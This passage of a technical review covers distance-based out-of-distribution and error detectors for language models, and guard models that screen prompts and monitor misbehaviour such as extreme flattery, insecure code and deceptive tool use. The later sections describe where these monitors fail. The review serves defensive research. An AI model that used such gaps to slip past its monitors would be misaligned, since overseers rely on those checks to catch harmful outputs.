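Summarisers, translators and chatbots have no class labels to group known texts, because almost every input has its own correct output. A detector therefore has no class means to measure distance from. Researchers have instead used a single mean for all known text, statistics for individual tokens, and the weight vectors a model uses to choose its next token. Some of these detectors still look for unfamiliar inputs, while others look for wrong answers.

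### A single mean and a background

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested two encoder-decoder models, a summariser (PEGASUS, which they fine-tuned on BBC news articles) and an English-to-French translator. They averaged the encoder's last-layer hidden states over the input tokens to get one vector for the input, and the decoder's over the output tokens to get one for the output. The input and output vectors each had their own reference mean and covariance.

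Distance from a single mean, the marginal version of the Mahalanobis score, also reacts to differences that are common in text of every kind. Ren and colleagues therefore subtract the distance to a broad background collection:

$$s_{\text{RMD}}(h) = (h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu) \;-\; (h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0).$$

$\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance for the ID texts, and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are those for the background, which was general web text. This is the relative Mahalanobis distance, which is high for unfamiliar text. If both groups follow normal distributions, it equals twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, up to a constant, so it uses the same idea as the ratio between a pretrained and a fine-tuned Llama 2.

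Suppose news articles and web text have the same mean and vary in two directions. In the first direction, both have a standard deviation of 1. In the second, the standard deviation is 1 for news and 5 for web text. A text that deviates by 5 in the first direction has a squared distance of 25 from both groups, so its relative distance is 0. A text that deviates by 3 in the second direction has a squared distance of 9 from news and 0.36 from web text, so its relative distance is 8.64. The first text is less familiar by plain Mahalanobis distance from news, but the second is less familiar by relative distance, because its deviation is rare in news and ordinary in web text.

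The table gives AUROCs for the summariser. Perplexity, the usual measure of a model's uncertainty about its own output $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for input $x$, is $\exp\big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\big)$.

| OOD data | Perplexity | Mahalanobis, input | Relative, input | Relative, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
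| Articles from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity was worse than guessing, so the summariser tended to be more confident on them than on BBC articles. A common error was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A model can produce a stock sentence like this with high confidence even though it looks nothing like a real summary. Ren and colleagues suggest this is why the output score works better than the input score for summaries.

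Since the method already requires background text, a developer could instead train a logistic regression classifier to separate the two groups of vectors. This classifier reached 0.997 on CNN and Daily Mail inputs, but the relative distance was better at measuring the degree of shift. It placed other publishers' news between BBC articles and dialogues, while the classifier's scores for near and distant sources largely overlapped.

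For the translator, the relative distance of the input had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 on every test set except legal texts, where it was 0.389. Nearly half of the distinct words in the legal texts also occurred in a sample of the ID data, the highest share of any test set. This overlap may explain the low AUROC, but it does not show whether the translator handles legal texts well.

A single mean can also misrepresent the known data. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that hidden states in a translation encoder form several groups, so unfamiliar text that falls between them can look familiar. This is not always a problem, since the marginal version worked as well as class means for Podolskiy and colleagues' intent classifiers.

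### Attention in place of averaging

AP-OOD, the method of Hofmann and colleagues, addresses the information lost when token vectors are averaged before any distance is computed. In their toy example, each text has two tokens, each represented by a vector of two numbers. Known texts have one token near $(1,1)$ and one near $(-1,-1)$, while unfamiliar texts have one near $(-1,1)$ and one near $(1,-1)$. Both kinds of text average to roughly $(0,0)$, so no score based on the average can separate them.

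AP-OOD changes the Mahalanobis distance in three steps:

1. It writes the squared distance as a sum over directions, $\sum_j (u_j\cdot \bar h - u_j\cdot\mu)^2$, where $\bar h$ is the average token vector. In the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, each $u_j$ is a principal component divided by the standard deviation along it.
2. For each direction, it replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which token $s$ has a weight proportional to $\exp(\beta\, u_j\cdot h_s)$. Tokens that point along $u_j$ therefore count for more. It pools all the training tokens in the same way to get a reference point for that direction.
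3. It learns the vectors $u_j$ from ID text by minimising the average squared distance minus $\sum_j \log\|u_j\|^2$. Without the second term, the vectors could shrink to zero and make every distance zero.

In the toy example with $u = (1,1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the tokens of a known text have dot products of 2 and -2 with $u$, so their weights are 0.982 and 0.018 and the pooled value is 1.93. The tokens of an unfamiliar text both have a dot product of 0, so the pooled value is 0. The reference point is also 1.93, which gives squared distances of 0 for the known text and 3.7 for the unfamiliar one. With $\beta = 0$, all tokens have equal weight, so both texts have a pooled value of 0.

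On the BBC summariser's inputs, AP-OOD had an average FPR95 of 4.7%, against 39.7% for plain Mahalanobis distance. The largest improvement was on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where FPR95 fell from 92.2% to 12.9%. The improvement seems to come from attention, because setting $\beta$ to 0 while still learning the directions gave an average of 58.6%, against 4.0% for $\beta = 0.25$ in the same experiment.

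Hofmann and colleagues chose $\beta$ and the number of directions for these results by testing detection on general web text, though they didn't train on outliers. With 10,000 web texts added for training, average FPR95 was 0.1% for AP-OOD, 1.0% for logistic regression on averaged vectors and 22.8% for relative Mahalanobis distance. The averaged vectors must therefore have contained most of the information needed to recognise unfamiliar articles. For Mahalanobis distance on this benchmark, the lack of information about which directions matter may be a bigger obstacle than averaging.

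AP-OOD helped much less with translation, where it still accepted most of the unfamiliar sentences. On the translator's outputs, perplexity had the second-lowest FPR95, ahead of Mahalanobis distance at 84.3%. Hofmann and colleagues attribute perplexity's relative success to the fact that a sentence has fewer valid translations than an article has valid summaries. A model's uncertainty about a translation is therefore less likely to reflect a choice between good answers.

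That success may depend on the particular model. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.913 on computing texts in their experiments but 0.343 in those of Ren and colleagues. Both teams trained translation models of the same basic design on the same data, but Ren and colleagues trained theirs for twenty times as many steps.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested a small decoder, Pythia-160M, on social media posts, company reports, medical articles and clinical notes. AP-OOD had an average AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.776 for perplexity and 0.678 for Mahalanobis distance, but its FPR95 was 55.8%. They point out that "in-distribution" is hard to define for a large language model because its training data are broad, often secret and spread over several phases.

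Detection on the input lets a system reject unfamiliar articles before generating summaries, which saves most of the computation for those articles. For a batch of 32 texts, the encoder took 28.4 milliseconds and AP-OOD took 6.6, while generating the summaries took about 35 seconds.

### Distances for each generated token

A simpler way to keep token-level information is to compute each token's distance and then average the distances. For tokens with a fixed mean and covariance, this average equals the squared distance of the averaged vector plus a term for the tokens' spread. Averaging the vectors first loses this term. In the toy example, where the noise around each point has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is 2 for known tokens and about 201 for unfamiliar ones, so this method separates the two kinds of text without attention.

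Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) use this method to find wrong or low-quality answers in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. Distance scores are attractive for this because they take little compute. But they require access to the model's training data, which developers rarely publish, as Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) note in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. Vazhentsev and colleagues instead compute the mean and covariance from tokens in answers that passed an automatic quality check, so "familiar" means similar to the model's good answers.

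Each method's score reflects how much average quality rises as a system rejects its most uncertain answers, scaled so that 0 is random rejection and 1 is the best possible order. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version scored close to or below zero on most of the datasets when computed from one averaged vector per answer, for both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Token-level distances usually did better, especially in the middle layers. Using only good answers as the reference improved the score by 0.2 to 0.3 on medical questions and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

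The strongest versions also use labelled answers to fit a linear regression that combines the distances from all layers with the probability of the generated answer. With Llama, this scored 0.816 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, compared with 0.405 for the probability alone. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.702 and 0.687.

This training makes the detector itself less reliable on unfamiliar data. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the regression on the other datasets and tested it on TruthfulQA, its score dropped from 0.353 to 0.122, below the 0.277 for the answer's probability. A version that combined the rankings from the two signals dropped less, from 0.308 to 0.283. The methods added 5% to 8% to the running time, compared with at least 315% for methods that generate several answers and compare them.

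### Tokens as classes

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu and colleagues avoid reference texts by treating each vocabulary token as a class. They adapt NCI and fDBD, two detectors from image classification, to find wrong answers, which they call hallucinations.

At each step, let $h$ be the hidden state that enters the output head and $\hat c$ the token with the highest logit. NCI keeps only the angle term of the classifier score, $\cos(w_{\hat c},\, h-\mu_G)\,\|w_{\hat c}\|$, where $w_{\hat c}$ is the token's weight vector and $\mu_G$ is now the mean of all training hidden states. NCI treats a high value of this term as confidence.

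The other score, fDBD, measures how far $h$ is from the point where the model would prefer another token. Tokens $\hat c$ and $c$ have equal logits on a flat boundary, and the distance from $h$ to it is

$$D(h,c) = \frac{\big|(w_{\hat c}-w_c)\cdot h + b_{\hat c}-b_c\big|}{\|w_{\hat c}-w_c\|}.$$

This is a lower bound on the change needed to make $c$ the top token, because $c$ would have to overtake every other token as well. The score averages this distance over the $k$ most likely alternatives and divides by the length of the centred hidden state:

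$$s_{\text{fDBD}}(h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top }k} \frac{D(h,c)}{\|h-\mu_G\|}.$$

Restricting the sum to likely alternatives keeps irrelevant symbols and rare words from diluting the signal.

Both formulas require $\mu_G$, which would take a pass through the entire training corpus to compute. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point at which the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible, on the argument that the mean of a well-trained classifier lies near the point of greatest uncertainty. If $W$ has one row per token, $b$ contains the biases, and $P$ subtracts the average over tokens, this point is

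$$-(W^\top P W)^{\dagger}\,W^\top P\, b.$$

The output head of Llama 3.2 has no biases, so $b = 0$ and the substitute is the origin. An answer's score is the average of its token scores.

The table gives AUROCs for separating Llama-3.2-3B's right answers from its wrong ones. The model reasoned step by step to answer questions on everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and mathematics (GSM8K and AQuA). SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between several generated answers, here three.

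| Score | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.660 | 0.739 | 0.660 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| fDBD, all tokens | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| fDBD, tuned $k$ | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |

The gains are consistent but modest. On CommonsenseQA, NCI performs about the same as softmax confidence. AQuA has only 254 questions, so each AQuA figure has a standard error of about 0.03, although these errors partly cancel when comparing methods on the same questions. Generation takes 31.9 milliseconds per token, to which NCI adds 0.6 and fDBD adds 0.8.

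With the larger Qwen3-32B, fDBD beat perplexity on all three datasets, but NCI was slightly worse than perplexity on GSM8K (0.758 against 0.769). Random sampling of tokens reduced performance only slightly. On CommonsenseQA, both methods still beat perplexity at every sampling temperature that Liu and colleagues tried.

The advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long. Averaging can smooth out noise from single steps in a long chain of reasoning, but the detector has few steps to average in a short answer.

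### Whether NCI needs collapse

The original argument for NCI relied on collapse, which next-token models are far from reaching. NCI still works on them, and its formula suggests why. With the origin as the mean and no biases, it reduces to

$$s_{\text{NCI}}(h) = \frac{w_{\hat c}\cdot h}{\|h\|} = \frac{z_{\hat c}}{\|h\|},$$

the largest logit divided by the length of the hidden state. Computing this requires no class means, and it can indicate confidence even if the hidden states for each token are widely scattered. Llama also normalises its final hidden states, which limits differences in length, so the score should rank steps much as the largest logit does.

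Like the energy score, NCI is therefore sensitive to the overall level of the logits, which softmax confidence ignores.

The origin is probably also a poor estimate of the true mean. For vectors of similar length, the average cosine of about 0.5 in the first LLaMA-7B implies a mean about 70% as long as a typical hidden state. Yet the origin gave better detection than a mean estimated from CommonsenseQA's training questions, with an AUROC of 0.661 against 0.628. The estimated mean comes from only one kind of question, so the true training mean might still improve detection. But the comparison shows that the origin's success as a substitute is not evidence for the geometry that motivated its use.

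On CommonsenseQA, NCI's AUROC rose from 0.578 with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.667 with the 8-billion version, and fDBD's rose from 0.589 to 0.669. Both scores were slightly lower with Qwen3-32B than with the 8-billion version. NCI's improvement between the two smaller models fits the idea that collapse is merely unfinished, which predicts better detection in larger models. But fDBD improved nearly as much, and its distance to a decision boundary is meaningful whether or not the classes have collapsed.

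### Is a wrong answer an unfamiliar input?

Liu and colleagues compare hallucination to a classifier's behaviour on an unseen class, where it must choose a known label even though none is correct. In their view, detecting either problem means measuring the model's uncertainty. Hofmann and colleagues distinguish the two tasks because an OOD detector flags inputs outside the training distribution, while many hallucination detectors flag questions that the model is unlikely to answer truthfully.

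A model can be wrong on familiar input and right on unfamiliar input. A popular myth may appear many times in the training data, so a model can repeat it in reply to an ordinary question. RoBERTa classified unfamiliar Yelp reviews slightly more accurately than the film reviews it was trained on.

Ren and colleagues measured the overlap by asking people to rate 100 summaries from each of four sources, then computing the Kendall rank correlation between each score and the ratings. A value of 1 means the score ranks the summaries exactly as people do, and 0 means no relation.

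| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance, input | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and output distance combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Among the 100 summaries of BBC articles, the relative distance had almost no relation to quality. Neither of its two correlations was distinguishable from zero, given a standard error of about 0.07. Across all four sources, it predicted quality better than perplexity did, because the summariser did worse on unfamiliar material. Perplexity became less useful on that material, and its correlation with the ratings was only 0.068 on casual dialogues. These results are a reason to combine the two scores in a system that must handle both familiar and unfamiliar text. Ren and colleagues did this by adding each summary's percentile ranks on the two scores.

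The tests of NCI and fDBD resemble the first column of this table. In these tests, right and wrong answers come from the same set of questions, so the results show that the scores can predict errors, but not that they can recognise an unfamiliar source. Softmax confidence misses a change of domain that doesn't affect the logits, and both scores may miss it too, since they depend on differences or levels among the logits.

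It is also unclear how much geometry adds to signals from the model's output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the available output signals into one strong detector of wrong answers. Adding hidden states raised its AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended generation and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues compared their scores with other detectors one at a time, so some of the advantage they found might disappear against a detector that combines several output signals.

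## Evidence from guards on deployed language systems

A guard is a program that screens requests to a language system, or the system's answers, and blocks or reports those that look unsafe. Most guards are classifiers trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text, so they can fail on kinds of text missing from those examples. Some recent guards add a geometric score to catch such text, and others rely entirely on geometry. Developers have tested these newer guards on benchmarks and in simulations, but a search found no published results from live traffic.

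### A guard that models only safe prompts

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes T3, a guard that learns from safe prompts alone. T3 uses three separate sentence encoders to turn each prompt into vectors of length one, and doesn't read the hidden states of the model it protects. Its reference data are about 40,000 ordinary prompts from public collections such as Alpaca and Dolly.

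T3 compares a batch of new prompts with the reference prompts by drawing balls around both. The ball around a reference prompt extends to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the reference prompts, and the ball around a new prompt extends to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the new ones. For each encoder, T3 then computes four features of a new prompt:

- whether it lies inside any reference prompt's ball
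- how many reference balls contain it, scaled by $k$ and the number of reference prompts
- whether its own ball contains any reference prompt
- what share of the reference prompts its own ball contains

A one-class support vector machine or a mixture of normal distributions learns which combinations of these 12 numbers are typical of safe prompts.

The table gives results for the version with the support vector machine. The last column shows the highest AUROC among the trained guards and commercial moderation services in the comparison.

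| Harmful text | T3 AUROC | T3 FPR95 | Best other guard, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 2.0% | 0.921 |
| CivilComments | 0.968 | 17.2% | 0.971 |
| OR-Bench | 0.934 | 25.2% | 0.931 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% | 0.837 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% | 0.889 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% | 0.853 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% | 0.842 |

Ganguly and colleagues define their error rate as the share of safe prompts that a guard flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. Their figures instead fit the usual FPR95, which here is the share of harmful prompts that a guard misses when it wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On OR-Bench, they tested 600 toxic prompts and 1,500 safe ones. T3's two versions had error rates of 22.17% and 25.17%. These rates match 133 and 151 of the toxic prompts, but no whole number of safe prompts gives either rate. The low rates that the paper presents as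 few false alarms therefore seem to be miss rates.

T3 does best when the harmful text comes from a different source than the safe text. OffensEval and CivilComments contain social-media posts and online comments, while the safe text consists of instructions and questions for chatbots. The tests include no harmless posts or comments, so T3 may be detecting the source instead of the harm. OR-Bench is a stricter test because it supplies both safe and toxic prompts, and T3 used 3,500 of the safe ones as reference data. T3 accepted about a quarter of the toxic prompts in that test.

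A prompt's score also depends on the other prompts in its batch. If a batch contains hundreds of similar harmful prompts, their nearest neighbours are one another, so their balls are small and contain no reference prompts. A single harmful prompt among safe ones has a larger ball, which is more likely to contain reference prompts and make the harmful prompt look familiar. When Ganguly and colleagues removed the two features based on the new prompts' own balls, FPR95 rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%.

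Batch size also matters because a familiar prompt's ball provably contains, on average, a share $k/n$ of the reference prompts, where $n$ is the number of new prompts. With $k = 5$, that is 0.05% in a batch of 10,000 but 16% in a batch of 32. A detector that learned typical values from large batches would need adjusting before scoring small ones.

Plain Mahalanobis distance on one encoder's vectors did much worse. Its AUROC was 0.623 on CivilComments and 0.252 on BeaverTails, where it tended to rank harmful prompts as more familiar than safe ones. In a separate illustration that used Alpaca prompts as the reference, the same distance reached 0.944 on toxic text. The difference may arise because a mixture of several collections is more spread out than Alpaca alone, so a single mean and covariance describe it poorly.

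T3 comes closest to deployment in its speed tests. Ganguly and colleagues built it into vLLM, widely used software for running language models, and had it check answers about every 20 words during generation. This added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6.0% for 5,000. These tests did not measure detection, and the model generating the text had only 125 million parameters.

### Distances inside a guard model

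In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator that had developed a customer-service assistant based on a language model. Their guard is a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. They trained it on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, all shorter than 100 characters to match the typical length of Transurban's customer queries.

AdaptiveGuard averages each prompt's token vectors from the second-to-last layer, then computes one mean for safe prompts, one for unsafe prompts and a shared covariance. It scores a prompt by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer mean, which is meant to find prompts unlike either class. An ordinary unsafe prompt therefore counts as familiar, and the classifier has to block it.

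The test contained 1,050 unsafe prompts in unusual formats and 954 ordinary prompts (314 safe and 640 unsafe). With the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training distances, the detector caught 95.5% of the unusual prompts, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, whereas a 99th-percentile threshold should produce only 1%. New texts of a familiar kind may lie farther from their class means than training texts do, which would explain the excess.

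AdaptiveGuard was trained with an extra loss that used 17,176 examples of unusual prompts to separate them from ordinary ones. The two-class models found to detect domain shift poorly had no such training, which may explain the apparent conflict between that finding and AdaptiveGuard's high detection rate. Differences in format or length may also have made many of the test prompts easy to recognise.

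### Unfamiliar misbehaviour

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, a benchmark called MOOD. It measures whether a guard can recognise kinds of model misbehaviour that were absent from its training data, such as extreme flattery or insecure code. Commercial guards may already have been trained on examples of all of these, so Feng and colleagues trained their own guards on 85,164 conversations that exclude them.

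They fitted one mean and covariance to the guard's final-layer vectors for safe conversations, using the last token. They then added the Mahalanobis distance $m(x)$ to the guard's own score:

$$s(x) = s_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, m(x).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the largest value that does not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations the guard catches. Choosing it requires no unfamiliar examples.

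Adding the distance to a guard based on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 raised the average detection rate over seven kinds of misbehaviour from 38.8% to 44.8%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Adding perplexity instead raised it to 43.1%, and adding both raised it to 45.7%. The benefit depends on the false-alarm rate allowed. In a separate comparison, the distance added 12.2 percentage points at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 1.2 points at 0.5%.

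Fine-tuned features worked better here than pretrained ones. With distances computed from the untuned Gemma 2's features, the detection rate was 39.4%, hardly better than the guard alone. Some test sets pair familiar prompts with a new kind of bad answer, which is closer to unseen-class shift than to domain shift, so the result fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning helps with unseen classes.

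The guard's features also showed signs of the geometry expected from a two-class model. In a plot of a larger guard's features, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and many unfamiliar conversations fell near the same line. Feng and colleagues suggest that training can erase distinctions that don't matter for the training data, which would explain why the unfamiliar conversations fell there. The distance helped most, in relative terms, on conversations far from the line. Even so, the Gemma guard with the distance caught only 1.8% of insecure code and less than 10% of deceptive tool use.

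### Conversations that leave their topic

A guard may also need to detect when a conversation strays from its intended subject. Pan (2026), in *Conversational Context Classification*, trained one-class support vector machines on hidden states from two untuned models with about 3 billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Pan trained each detector on 20 statements about machine learning or AI safety, set its threshold using another 20 examples, half of them off-topic, and tested it on a final 20. The paper reports the results only in charts, which show good performance in some layers and worse in others.

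Ten on-topic test examples are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Even if a detector accepts all ten, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Testing many layers and highlighting the best one also favours lucky results. The examples are also easy to tell apart; one off-topic question, for instance, asks for a cocktail recipe. The study shows that the method can run on hidden states, but provides little evidence of how it would perform when a customer gradually changes the subject.

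### Why rare requests cause so many false alarms

Benchmarks usually contain similar numbers of familiar and unfamiliar texts, but unfamiliar requests may be rare in real traffic. If a share $\pi$ of requests is unfamiliar, and the detector flags a share $r$ of these and a share $f$ of normal requests, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a system receives a million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are unfamiliar. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal requests produces 49,950 false alarms. Even if the detector catches all 1,000 unfamiliar requests, only about 2% of its alarms are correct. At one minute per alarm, a person would need about 850 hours to check them all.

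A threshold that accepts 99.9% of normal traffic reduces false alarms to 999. At best, half the alarms are then correct, and checking them all takes 33 hours. But a detector with this stricter threshold also misses more unfamiliar requests. The table shows the effect for two detectors whose scores are normally distributed, with equal spread for both kinds of request.

| AUROC | Normal traffic accepted | False alarms | Unfamiliar requests caught | Correct alarms |
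|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 49,950 | 950 | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 99.9% | 999 | 579 | 37% |
| 0.90 | 95% | 49,950 | 567 | 1.1% |
| 0.90 | 99.9% | 999 | 101 | 9% |

This detector misses nine in ten unfamiliar requests at the stricter threshold, despite its seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.90. AUROC and FPR95 do not directly measure this miss rate, so a developer needs to know the detection rate at the false-alarm rate the system can tolerate.

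In AdaptiveGuard's test, 96.8% of alarms were correct because more than half of the prompts were unusual. If only one prompt in 1,000 were unusual and the error rates stayed the same, AdaptiveGuard would produce about 34,800 false alarms per million requests, and fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

Strict thresholds also require more data. Only two of MOOD's 2,160 safe test conversations would lie beyond a 99.9% threshold, and it would take about 10,000 conversations to get ten beyond it.

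Whether 50,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. Answering a clarifying question takes a customer a few seconds, so a bank might tolerate many of them. The false alarm rate would have to be much lower if each alarm blocked an account or sent the case to a human reviewer.

### Drifting traffic and updated models

A threshold stays accurate only while normal traffic resembles the data used to set it. A new product, a news event or a change in the user interface can alter what people ask. If scores are normally distributed and such a change raises the average score of normal requests by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.6% at the looser threshold. At the stricter one, it rises almost fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.48%.

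Such a shift is too small to see in a single request but easy to detect by averaging many. The average score of 2,500 independent requests has a standard error of 0.02 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is five standard errors. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses this principle to look for suspicious streams of requests, comparing a whole window of traffic with a benign reference instead of judging each query alone. The same kind of test could warn a developer that a threshold needs recalibrating, although it wouldn't identify which requests had changed or whether the change was harmful.

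When a developer updates a model, the old class means and covariance describe hidden states that the model no longer produces. *TrajGuard* (2026), for example, tracks the Mahalanobis distance of a chat model's hidden states from benign ones while the model writes its answer. Such a guard needs new reference statistics and a new threshold whenever the chat model changes, so the developer has to keep the reference texts as well as the statistics. T3 avoids this problem because its encoders are separate from the model it protects.

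AdaptiveGuard updates itself by training LoRA matrices on the prompts it flags. In simulations, it needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate on a new kind of unsafe prompt, compared with four for Meta's Llama Guard. After the updates, its F1 score for classifying ordinary prompts was 0.85, compared with 0.80 when Yang and colleagues updated all the weights instead.

But the simulation used only unsafe prompts that the detector had correctly flagged. In real traffic, where most alarms may be false, treating every flagged prompt as unsafe would train the guard to block harmless requests. The simulation also doesn't show whether the distance score still works after an update, because the original model had flagged all the prompts beforehand.

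### Unfamiliar and harmful are different

To measure how often unfamiliar but harmless requests cause false alarms, Feng and colleagues machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. The same combination caught almost no insecure code, even though this was one of the failures the distance was supposed to find.

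Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.6%, and the average detection rate for misbehaviour stayed at 44.8%. The covariance formula explains why so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose $n$ reference texts have variance $s^2$ along one direction, and a developer adds $m$ texts that deviate by $d$ along it. If $m$ is much smaller than $n$, the variance becomes about $s^2 + md^2/n$, and the direction's contribution to the squared distance of a similar text is

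$$\frac{d^2}{s^2 + md^2/n} < \frac{n}{m}.$$

With 40,000 reference texts, $s = 0.1$ and $d = 10$, adding 20 examples lowers the contribution from 10,000 to about 1,700. But the repair also makes any other text that deviates in the same direction look less suspicious. It works only after someone has noticed the false alarms and confirmed that the texts are harmless.

T3's multilingual results need the same check. Its AUROC on harmful prompts was about 0.98 in each of 14 languages, which Ganguly and colleagues interpret as evidence that the signal of harm does not depend on language. But they describe the reference prompts as English and report no separate results for harmless prompts in the other languages, so T3 may be responding partly to the language rather than the harm.

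A request can also be familiar but harmful. Ganguly and colleagues tested this with HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired chatbot responses, using the response people preferred in each pair as safe reference data and the rejected one as harmful text. Every method they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5. Paired responses often differ by only a few words, and many preferred responses contain toxic language. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that T3 depends on carefully chosen reference data, and they recommend combining it with a method that can reason about intent.

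This limits automatic recalibration. If a developer adds unchecked recent traffic to the reference data, the detector starts treating common harmful requests as normal. The distance score then can't catch them, however accurately it measures familiarity.
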